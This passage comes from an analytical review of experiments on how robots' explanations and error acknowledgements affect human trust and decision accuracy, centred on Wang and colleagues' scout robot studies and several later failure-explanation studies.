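| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| Mission success | 52.2% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 77.4% | 91.7% | 94.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except compliance. The share of correct decisions rose by 20 percentage points with the confidence message, but someone who had measured only compliance would have concluded that explanations did not reliably change people's behaviour.

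A person who always obeyed the faulty robot would have made the correct decision 83% of the time. People who heard no explanation scored only 71.9%. They had seen the robot make mistakes and had started to doubt it, but mostly when it was right. People who heard either explanation scored above 83%.

None of the differences for the reliable robot was significant. Wang and colleagues think its teammates may never have needed to examine what it told them. User studies with 12,700 participants, summarized in slides posted by the National Academies, similarly found that explanations help more when an AI system is wrong. Still, people ignored 12.2% of the reliable robot's advice when it stated its confidence, compared with 6.6% when it gave no explanation. The groups were small, so this difference may well be due to chance, but a robot that expresses some doubt could plausibly lead people to reject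 good advice. A larger experiment should check for this effect.

The comparison has two weaknesses visible only in the companion paper. One is that only the groups that received explanations had people with incomplete records. Nearly a fifth of the about 100 people who began in the table's two explanation groups are missing from the results. If the people who dropped out disliked reading the longer messages, those who remained were probably more attentive than the people who received no explanation.

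The other limitation is that the people who heard no explanation took part in an earlier round of the study. This matters most when comparing mission success. With the reliable robot, both groups from the first round completed about three quarters of their missions, and both groups from the second completed more than nine in ten, although the later groups made no more correct decisions than the earlier ones. So something other than better judgement may have made missions easier to complete in the second round. The rise in correct decisions with the faulty robot is more convincing, because there was no similar rise with the reliable one.

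### An explanation that did not help

The other group in that first round heard the robot describe the readings from its chemical sensor and camera, but not from its microphone. The robot also added a sentence about the gear when it recommended wearing it. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) reported the results as a pilot study of 121 people. People who heard these explanations felt that they understood the robot better, and their average rating of their understanding rose from 5.2 to 5.8. They did not complete significantly more missions or trust the robot's ability significantly more.

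The explanation didn't give people enough information to decide what to do. Teammates could work out that the camera was missing gunmen, but when the robot next reported that the camera had detected nobody, they still couldn't tell whether the building was safe. Always wearing the gear would have been safest, but the missions had a time limit. Wang and colleagues therefore added the microphone readings and the confidence levels in the second round, since either could help a person decide about a particular building.

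In the combined results, people who heard only the two sensor readings from the faulty robot rated their trust at 4.28, compared with 4.31 for those who heard no explanation. They made 74.0% of their decisions correctly, compared with 71.9%. The extra detail had little effect on trust or correct decisions unless it helped people tell the robot's good advice from its bad advice.

A later experiment on a different task was also disappointing. Patton, Wickens and Smith (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, had people look for a hostile ship with an automated aid that highlighted the most likely one. Half of the participants also read an explanation of the aid's choice. People often followed the aid and did better as a result, but the explanation had little effect on any aspect of their performance. Knowing why the aid highlighted a ship doesn't necessarily help people tell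 when it has highlighted the wrong one.

### How often people followed wrong advice

The most direct way to test calibration is to measure how often people follow advice when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. An explanation that calibrates trust leads people to follow wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often, while one that is merely persuasive leads them to follow both more often.

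Wang and colleagues do not report these numbers, but their averages are enough for an estimate. Let e be the robot's error rate, a the share of right advice that people follow, and b the share of wrong advice that they follow. People comply when they follow either kind of advice, so compliance, c, is:

c = (1 − e)a + eb

They decide correctly when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so the share of correct decisions, d, is:

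d = (1 − e)a + e(1 − b)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the right advice and leaves c − d = e(2b − 1). Rearranging this gives the share of wrong advice followed:

b = (c − d + e) / (2e)

Adding the equations instead gives the share of right advice followed:

a = (c + d − e) / (2(1 − e))

For the faulty robot without an explanation, c is 0.742, d is 0.719 and e is 0.167. The share of wrong advice followed is therefore (0.742 − 0.719 + 0.167) / 0.334, or about 57%. The same calculation for each kind of message gives these estimates, which are not figures published by Wang and colleagues:

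| Message from the faulty robot | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensor readings | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

With the confidence message, people followed about half as much of the robot's wrong advice and ignored far less of its right advice, as expected if the message calibrated their trust. These changes partly cancel out in the overall compliance rate, which rose by only ten points, so the compliance rate alone does not show the improvement.

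The estimates depend on three assumptions. The first is that there are only two possible decisions, so anyone who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. This holds here because people either wear the gear or don't. The other two are that both percentages count the same decisions and that everyone received wrong advice at the same rate.

The last of these assumptions may not hold, because people who died and started again could receive more than 24 recommendations, and the proportion of wrong ones may have differed. The result does not seem very sensitive to this. If 12.5% of the advice was wrong, people followed an estimated 59% of the wrong advice without an explanation and 21% with the confidence message. If 25% was wrong, the estimates are 55% and 35%.

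Restarts could also skew the estimates. If the gunmen stayed in the same buildings, a person searching the town again would remember where they were and reject the robot's advice for that reason. People without an explanation probably restarted more often, so they had more chances to do this. If so, they may have followed more than 57% of the wrong advice they received on a first visit. Someone with the original records could settle this by counting only first visits.

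Neither share reflects how serious a mistake is. The faulty robot's errors were all missed dangers, so following wrong advice could be fatal, while ignoring right advice might only waste a minute. A builder choosing between two explanations would want to weight each mistake by how serious it is. The faulty robot also never raised a false alarm, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley considered a main cause of disuse.

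### Did people trust the faulty robot too much?

Without explanations, people rated a robot that was always right 2.08 points higher than one that was wrong in a sixth of its recommendations. When both robots stated their confidence, the gap was 0.03 points. The near-equal ratings look like a failure if trust should match ability, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may seem problematic.

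They answer that the explanation made the faulty robot more useful. A scout that is sometimes wrong but warns when it is unsure can be nearly as helpful as one that is never wrong. The decisions support this, since people whose faulty robot stated its confidence decided correctly 91.9% of the time, slightly more than the 87.8% for people whose reliable robot did the same. The two-sensor explanation also supports it. If people simply trusted any robot that explained itself, they should have trusted the robot that gave this explanation more, but they did not.

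The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed. After a successful mission, a person could reasonably agree with one item, that the faulty robot has a "specialized capability that can increase our performance". The wording is a weaker explanation for answers to another item, on whether the robot is capable of its job, because a scout is less capable if its camera cannot see gunmen.

Wang and colleagues' answer convincingly explains how people behaved, but it doesn't show that the rating measures calibration. In Sanneman and Shah's terms, the explanations improved local trust (trust in particular recommendations) but nearly erased the difference in global trust between a good robot and a bad one. That would matter to a commander who had to choose which robot to repair, or which to send ahead when its messages might not get through.

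### Explanations that people hear beforehand

An older set of experiments shows that an explanation can increase trust without improving judgement. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether slides of the countryside around Fort Sill, an army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

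The students first assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had received an explanation of why the aid might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Wang and colleagues point out that the students heard this explanation before they started, and that it was not designed to help them judge individual slides. A student who knew why the aid might go wrong could forgive its mistakes, but still couldn't tell which slides it would get wrong. Such an explanation can make people follow more of the aid's advice, both right and wrong, which helps if the aid is better than the person and does harm if it is worse.

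The scout robot's confidence level, by contrast, changed from building to building. It fell when the sensors disagreed, which happened when the robot was likely to be wrong. This link to likely errors seems more important than when people heard the explanation. A robot could say at the start of a mission, "My camera cannot detect gunmen, so listen for what my microphone picks up," and its teammate could apply that to every building. Neither group of researchers gave people the same information at different times, so their results cannot separate the effect of timing from that of content.

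The confidence level also helped only because it was informative. If the robot had overestimated its camera and reported 95% confidence everywhere, people could not have learned from it when to trust the robot. Sanneman and Shah similarly distinguish how well a robot does its task from how well it explains itself. A robot may recognise objects accurately but be poor at identifying the unusual cases in which it will fail. A builder can check this before recruiting participants by comparing the robot's stated confidence when it is right and when it is wrong.

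### Feeling informed and being informed

In the main experiment, people who heard the confidence message felt that they understood how the robot made its decisions. This worried Wang and colleagues, because people cannot learn from a figure such as 78% how the robot arrived at it. They had measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood, so they could not tell whether anyone actually did.

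In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students from an American military school, each of whom completed eight missions with what they believed were eight different robots. Half of the robots stated their confidence and half gave no explanation. As an added test, the students had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair after each mission. The correct answer was the units that processed sound and video.

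The researchers also changed the rules in ways that make the results easier to interpret. Each town had 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three of them. A teammate who entered a dangerous building without gear lost three minutes instead of restarting the mission. The team had ten minutes to search the town, and the gear took 40 seconds to put on and take off, so a teammate who wore it in every building would have had no time left to search.

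| Measure | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Identified the faulty parts | 41.4% | 27.5% |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

The confidence message made the students feel better informed, but they were less likely to know what was wrong with the robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who saw the robot's stated confidence relied on the number and did not think about where the advice came from, while students who did not see it had to work out for themselves what was going wrong. A questionnaire asking students how well they understood the robot would have suggested that the message helped. The test is narrow, with a single question about repairs, and the students who failed it still made better decisions, but it covers exactly the knowledge a technician would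 need.

Without an explanation, the students followed 89.3% of the advice from robots they said they hardly trusted. With the confidence message, they reported much more trust but complied less. This is an extreme case of the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See described. Timing may be part of the reason, since the students followed the advice during the mission but rated the robot afterwards, when they knew how badly its mistakes had affected them.

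Wang and colleagues take the compliance figure of 78.9% as a sign of good calibration because the robot was right 80% of the time. As the imaginary people showed, such a match proves little unless we also know how many decisions were correct. The earlier formula, with an error rate of 20%, gives firmer evidence, and its estimate is safer here than before because there were no restarts. By this estimate, the students followed roughly a third of the wrong advice with the confidence message and virtually all of it without the message. The exact figure without the message is just over 100%, which is impossible, but rounding in the published averages can explain it.

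This experiment also avoids some weaknesses of the first. The same students worked with both kinds of robot, in varying orders, so differences between groups cannot explain the results. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that an informative confidence level can improve people's decisions in this kind of simulation. They do not show that it would help in a real building, where a teammate might have less time to think about a percentage and might not learn right away whether the robot was right.

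Some of the robots also admitted their mistakes and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. The students never worked with the same robot again, so they could not see whether it kept its promise.

### Measuring trust as it changes

Averaging trust ratings over several missions hides how they changed from one mission to the next. In the experiment with the military students, half of the robots looked like dogs. After the first mission, students rated the doglike robots at 3.58 for trust and the more mechanical ones at 4.39. The difference was no longer significant from the second mission onwards, so an experiment with only one mission would have measured first impressions.

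The timing of a robot's mistakes also affects trust. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues (2013), who found that an early drop in a robot's reliability reduced trust more than a later one. Two groups can therefore give different trust ratings because one saw mistakes sooner, even if both saw the same number.

In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues looked more closely at 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot, to see whether a robot could infer its teammate's trust from the teammate's behavior. Compliance was a poor guide, since its correlation with stated trust was close to zero in the first mission and only 0.275 in the third. The correlation between trust and correct decisions was stronger and grew from 0.256 to 0.538.

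They also looked at what people did just before and just after the robot made a mistake. Those who rejected the wrong advice and then followed the next recommendation, which was right, reported the most trust. People who followed both recommendations, rejected both, or followed the wrong one and rejected the right one reported less trust, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on knowing when the robot is right than on believing that it is right.

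That supports their answer about the faulty robot's high ratings but doesn't prove it. The analysis combined data from people who had heard different explanations. A good explanation could have improved people's decisions and separately made them like the robot more, which would produce the same correlation. People also gave their ratings after the mission, so they may have been rating how well it had gone.

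*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a way to track trust more closely. Seventy-five people took a memory test in which they had to pick out an image they had seen before. In each of 40 rounds, they chose an image, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then made a final choice. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

Asking for a choice before the advice also solves a problem with the scout experiments. A nervous teammate who already intended to wear the gear counts as complying whenever the robot declares a building dangerous, even though the robot did not influence the decision. If the teammate chose first and could then change their mind, the experimenter would know which recommendations changed the teammate's choice, and whether an explanation led people to abandon a wrong decision or a right one.

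## What experiments on explaining errors have found

Wang and colleagues' robots explained their advice before anyone knew whether it was right, but robots often have to explain an error that people have just watched them make. Designers must decide what the explanation should contain, whether words are enough, and whether the robot should mention the error at all. Experimenters have tested all of these choices, but few have checked whether the robot deserved the trust it gained.

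### What to include

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied what a person needs to hear to get a stuck robot working again. They simulated a one-armed mobile robot carrying objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, including the object being missing, too far away or hidden behind something else.

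Each participant first tried to identify the cause of and solution to each of six failures without help. They then did the same for twelve more, with one of four kinds of explanation or none. When the robot couldn't find an object, the shortest explanation was "Robot could not find the object." A second version added the cause, "because the object is hidden from view". A third instead added history, meaning the last step the robot had completed, which was scanning the objects around it. The fourth included both the cause and the history.

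Das and colleagues analysed the answers of 70 people and found that those who heard the cause of a failure improved more at identifying failures than those who heard an explanation without the cause or no explanation. Choosing a solution is a better test, because an explanation that states the cause almost gives away the answer when people are asked to identify the failure. People who heard the cause improved more at choosing solutions than people who heard no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who heard an explanation without the cause. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of the study, did find that advantage. In Thielstrom and colleagues' test of failure templates, people also chose remedies better when they heard a reason.

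The evidence for including history is weaker. Das and colleagues compared everyone who heard the history with people who heard nothing. About half of those who heard the history also heard the cause, so the cause could account for much of the difference. The groups were also small, with 13 to 15 people each, and the researchers did not measure trust.

In a second study, Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write the explanations from the robot's state. It learned from kitchen simulations, and its explanations in a simulated office were right 82% of the time on average. The 41 participants in this study did about as well with the network's explanations as with hand-written ones. However, the researchers had trained ten versions of the network and tested people with the one that did best in the office simulations. A network facing new failures would probably make more mistakes. The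 network had particular trouble telling whether an object was too far away or too close to others, and a person who heard the wrong explanation might move the object the wrong way.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted the four kinds of explanation to a robot that its operator cannot see directly. They analysed 238 sets of responses to videos of a simulated robot inspecting a petrol station. For each video, participants said what they thought had happened and how confident they were, then read the robot's explanation and answered again. A control group read only the robot's goal. The table gives part of each explanation for a flat battery and shows how participants' answers changed across all the failures.

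| Content | Part of the wording | Identifying the fault | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B." | Little change | Little change |
| Failed action | "I could not navigate on my planned path to my destination." | No significant effect | Little change |
| Failed action and cause | "because I had been working hard previously and was low on power" | Better | Higher |
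| Failed action and history | "Then I slowed to a stop and I could not continue" | No significant effect | Higher |
| All three | "I slowed to a stop because I had been working hard previously" | Better | Higher |

People who read the history without the cause became more confident but no more accurate. If anything, their accuracy fell slightly. Robb and colleagues warn that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences outside the laboratory. An operator who is sure of the wrong fault may send the wrong repair crew instead of running a check first. A robot that doesn't know why it stopped would do better to say so than to describe the stop at greater length.

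People who read all three parts trusted the robot most, and significantly more than those who read only the goal or the failed action. But every participant saw the same robot fail in five of seven missions, so the extra trust is hard to count as a success. The improvement in identifying faults is the more useful result, although, as noted above, the explanation nearly supplied the answer.

Specialists may want less detail. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, showed videos of three underwater missions to 21 people who worked with software for such vehicles. When the vehicle spiralled upwards, some participants read several possible reasons in detail, some read one reason in detail, and others read several reasons in brief. Those who read the brief list rated their understanding at 5.86 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.31 for the detailed list and 5.00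 for the single reason. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust. The study was small, with only seven people in each group, and participants rated their own understanding. Wang and colleagues' experiment with military students showed that people can feel better informed when they are not.

### Words or a display

A robot with a screen nearby could show its reasoning as it works instead of summarising it afterwards. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *A tale of two explanations*, using a Baxter robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. This task is hard to follow by eye because people cannot see the forces the robot has to use to push or squeeze the cap.

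The robot learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measured force. Its planner had learned which sequences of actions usually open a bottle, and its neural network predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot did best when it combined the two.

Edmonds and colleagues showed 150 students one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. Thirty students saw only the videos. The others also saw a live display of the planner's choices, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a written summary at the end. An example summary listed the key actions as "pushing the cap three times and twisting the cap three times".

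The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new video without any explanation and predicted which of eight actions the robot would take next at each step. The table compares each group with the students who had seen only the videos.

| Explanation | Trust | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | No significant difference | Better |
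| Planner's choices | Higher | Better |
| Forces | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Planner's choices and forces | Higher | Better |

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that summaries in words are not an effective way to gain trust. But the summary did improve people's predictions of what the robot would do, and no display improved them significantly more. Those predictions matter more to a designer who wants people to understand the robot. The researchers treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but someone could correctly predict that a robot will drop the bottle and not trust it at all.

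The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of words from the effect of pictures. The summary came after the robot had finished, while the displays ran as it worked and gave more detail. A spoken commentary on each step might have done as well as the planner display. The researchers excluded 13 people who had not understood the force display. If these people came from the groups that saw it, those who remained in those groups may have been more attentive than people in the other groups.

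On the bottle with the most complex lock, the neural network that used the forces did better on its own than the planner did. Yet seeing the planner's choices significantly increased people's trust, while seeing the forces did not. A designer who chose displays by how much trust they produced would therefore give a less faithful explanation, because it would leave out the information that mattered most on that bottle.

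Some people cannot use a display. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken explanations on a four-legged robot that guides people who cannot see. A camera detected obstacles, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 turned the detections into remarks meant to be no longer than eight words.

Twelve people each followed the robot along a corridor six times. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. The robot spoke in three ways:

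- It mentioned obstacles only, about every three seconds, for example "Chairs detected left side, far away."
- It also used its planned route, at the same rate, so it could announce turns.
- It used the route and a longer record of what the camera had seen, and spoke about every two seconds.

People were more satisfied with the explanations in the second setting, which they rated 3.74 out of 5, than with those of the more talkative robot, which they rated 3.26. This difference was significant. The obstacle-only robot scored 3.30, but its difference from the second setting could have been due to chance. Trust was also higher in the second setting (3.81) than in the third (3.49), though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

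Participants' satisfaction with the explanations correlated very strongly with their trust in the robot (0.949, where the maximum is 1). This doesn't show that better explanations caused the trust. Participants answered both questionnaires after the same walk, so how smoothly it went could have raised or lowered both scores. Some had minor collisions because the camera software did not recognise walls or support beams. The trust questionnaire also asked about the robot's communication, so it partly measured the same thing as the satisfaction questionnaire. No one walked with a silent robot after the practice session, so the experiment can't show whether explanations increased trust.

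The two visually impaired participants' comments deserve more attention than the correlation. Unlike some of the sighted people, neither complained that the third setting was too much. Both liked how definite the robot sounded, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But the robot sometimes announced a turn that did not exist. A confident tone may reassure people who can't check what the robot tells them, but it gives them no warning of such mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the robot's admission of doubt helped people reject bad advice.

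### How long the effect lasts

An explanation may matter most when a robot is new. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested this in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* by having 60 people play Snake, a computer game they could not pause, while a small robot called Cozmo drove across a large illustrated map beside them. Participants had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares. Someone who trusts a robot to work alone should watch it less and play more, so the researchers used performance in the game to measure trust.

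Each participant saw three journeys of about a minute each, on maps of Egypt, outer space and a city. The robot made no error on one journey, an early error on another and a late error on the third, and the order varied. Half of the participants heard only which squares to watch for. On the space map, the other half also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets", and that they should press the button if it hit a comet anyway.

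On the first two maps, people who heard the explanation pressed more keys in the game and lost less often. By the third map, the difference had largely disappeared. For both measures, the effect of the explanation varied significantly from map to map, but it was not significant on any single map or overall. Rosenthal and Carter think that people who had heard no explanation had learned by then how the robot behaved. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map itself could also explain the change.

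The extra attention to the game did not make people slower to report errors. This is encouraging, because paying less attention to a robot is a good sign only if people still notice its errors. Participants pressed keys more slowly around the time of an error, which the researchers interpret as a loss of trust. But participants had to reach for a button beside the laptop to report each error, and this alone could have interrupted their game.

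In questionnaires after each journey, people reported trusting the robot less if it had made an error, but the explanation had no overall effect on their ratings. Questionnaires alone would not have revealed the early difference in attention. The result also suggests that a robot could give such an explanation to newcomers and then stop repeating it. This would not apply if the cause changed from one error to the next, since people couldn't learn it once and for all.

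### Whether to admit the error

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each took turns with a one-armed robot to solve six tangrams, which are puzzles made of geometric shapes.

The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It could freeze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or fail to close its gripper and carry on as if it had picked something up. Each participant saw three reactions, one after each failure:

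- The robot carried on without mentioning the failure.
- It said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and asked the person to make any fixes.
- It named the cause and apologised, for example "I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object." If it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, it also corrected the error.

After grasping and placement errors, people trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the failure in either way. One participant said of the silent robot, "I was very lost and unsure whether to help or not".

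The third reaction combined an explanation, an apology and a repair, so it is unclear which of them raised trust. Lee and colleagues' study of the household robot had the same problem. The vaguer reaction included neither a cause nor a repair, yet it did not score significantly lower. An apology and a request for help may therefore provide much of the benefit, although a larger study might find a difference.

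After a freeze, the robot had nothing to repair, and naming the cause brought no significant benefit. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that mentioning a pause may draw attention to something people would have taken for normal processing. It may be better not to mention a harmless pause, but if the pause was a sign of overheating, the person would need to know, regardless of the effect on their trust.

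An apology that doesn't explain the failure can also restore some trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on construction work. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in the material delivery task and 38% in the information-gathering task. Most of the recovery came from ratings of the robot's communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, since an apology is not evidence that the robot will do better next time.

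### Letting later successes restore trust

A robot can also say nothing and do the task properly next time. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by showing 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5.

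The researchers combined these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in betting on the coin) to 5 (very confident in betting on the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after the first video. Some versions of the video ended after the robot failed. In others, the robot went on to put the bottle in the bin.

| What the robot did first | Video ended with the failure | Robot then succeeded |
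|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no error | | +1.31 |

The planned test gave only weak evidence that the five failures differed, so the order of the rows is uncertain. The effect of eventual success is much clearer. After everyone watched two more successes, 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still had a slightly lower average score, at 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the others.

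These results help explain why people in the tangram study considered freezing the mildest failure: the robot there resumed and placed its piece. When Violette and colleagues' robot froze and gave up, its score fell sharply unless it went on to succeed. People seem to care more about whether the robot finishes than about the pause.

Betting gives people a reason to answer carefully, but a choice between betting on the robot and betting on a fair coin shows little about how much they trust the robot. If they think it will succeed with probability p, betting on it costs them an average of 2(1 − p) dollars, while betting on the coin costs an average of $1. The robot is the better bet whenever p is above one half, so someone who expects it to succeed 55% of the time should bet the same way as someone who expects 99%. Only their confidence ratings can distinguish these two people, and the ratings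 don't affect how much money they receive. An experimenter could learn more by varying the odds. For example, if the coin were replaced by a lottery that wins 80% of the time, people should bet on the robot only if they expect it to succeed more than 80% of the time.

The study included no explanations, so it can't show that they are unnecessary. An explanation can also teach people more than watching the robot succeed. Of those who saw the robot throw away the flask, 42% thought it had done the task correctly. Watching it handle two bottles properly would not teach them that it confuses flasks with bottles, but the explanation "I mistook the flask for the bottle" would. This error did not measurably harm the robot's reputation, so a designer concerned only with trust would have no reason to make the robot admit it, even though the flask's owner would want to know.

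### Which studies can speak to calibration

A test of calibration has to vary both how well the robot performs and what it says. Wang and colleagues did this with their reliable and faulty robots, but most of these studies varied only one.

| Study | Did the robot's performance vary? | Did the explanation vary separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and Carter | Yes, with or without an error | Yes |
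| Violette and colleagues | Yes, with failures and successes | No, there were no explanations |
| *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* | Yes, with failures and successes | No, the robot's reaction depended on the outcome |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Only in the type of failure | Partly, since repairs came with the fullest explanation |
| Robb and colleagues | No, five failures in seven missions for everyone | Yes |
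| Edmonds and colleagues | No, one success and one failure for everyone | Yes |
| Young and colleagues | Not by design | Yes |
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | No, the same three missions for everyone | Yes |
| Das and colleagues | No, only failures in the test | Yes |

The studies by Robb, Edmonds, Tabatabaei and Young, each with colleagues, show at most that some explanations or reactions are associated with higher trust. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues found no significant difference in trust, and Das and colleagues did not measure it.

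Only Rosenthal and Carter separately varied whether the robot made an error and whether people heard an explanation, and one of their results bears on calibration. People who had heard what the robot was programmed to avoid gave it higher ratings for malfunctioning when it made an error than when it made none. Without the explanation, the difference was not significant. The explanation seems to have given people a standard to judge the robot by. But this was one of many questions, and people's ratings of trust showed no such pattern.

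Combining two of these designs would give a stronger test. Before each of the inspection robot's missions, people could see its battery level on the screen and bet on whether it would succeed. If they had learned from an earlier explanation that the robot stops when its power is low, they should bet on failure when the battery is nearly flat and on success when it is full.
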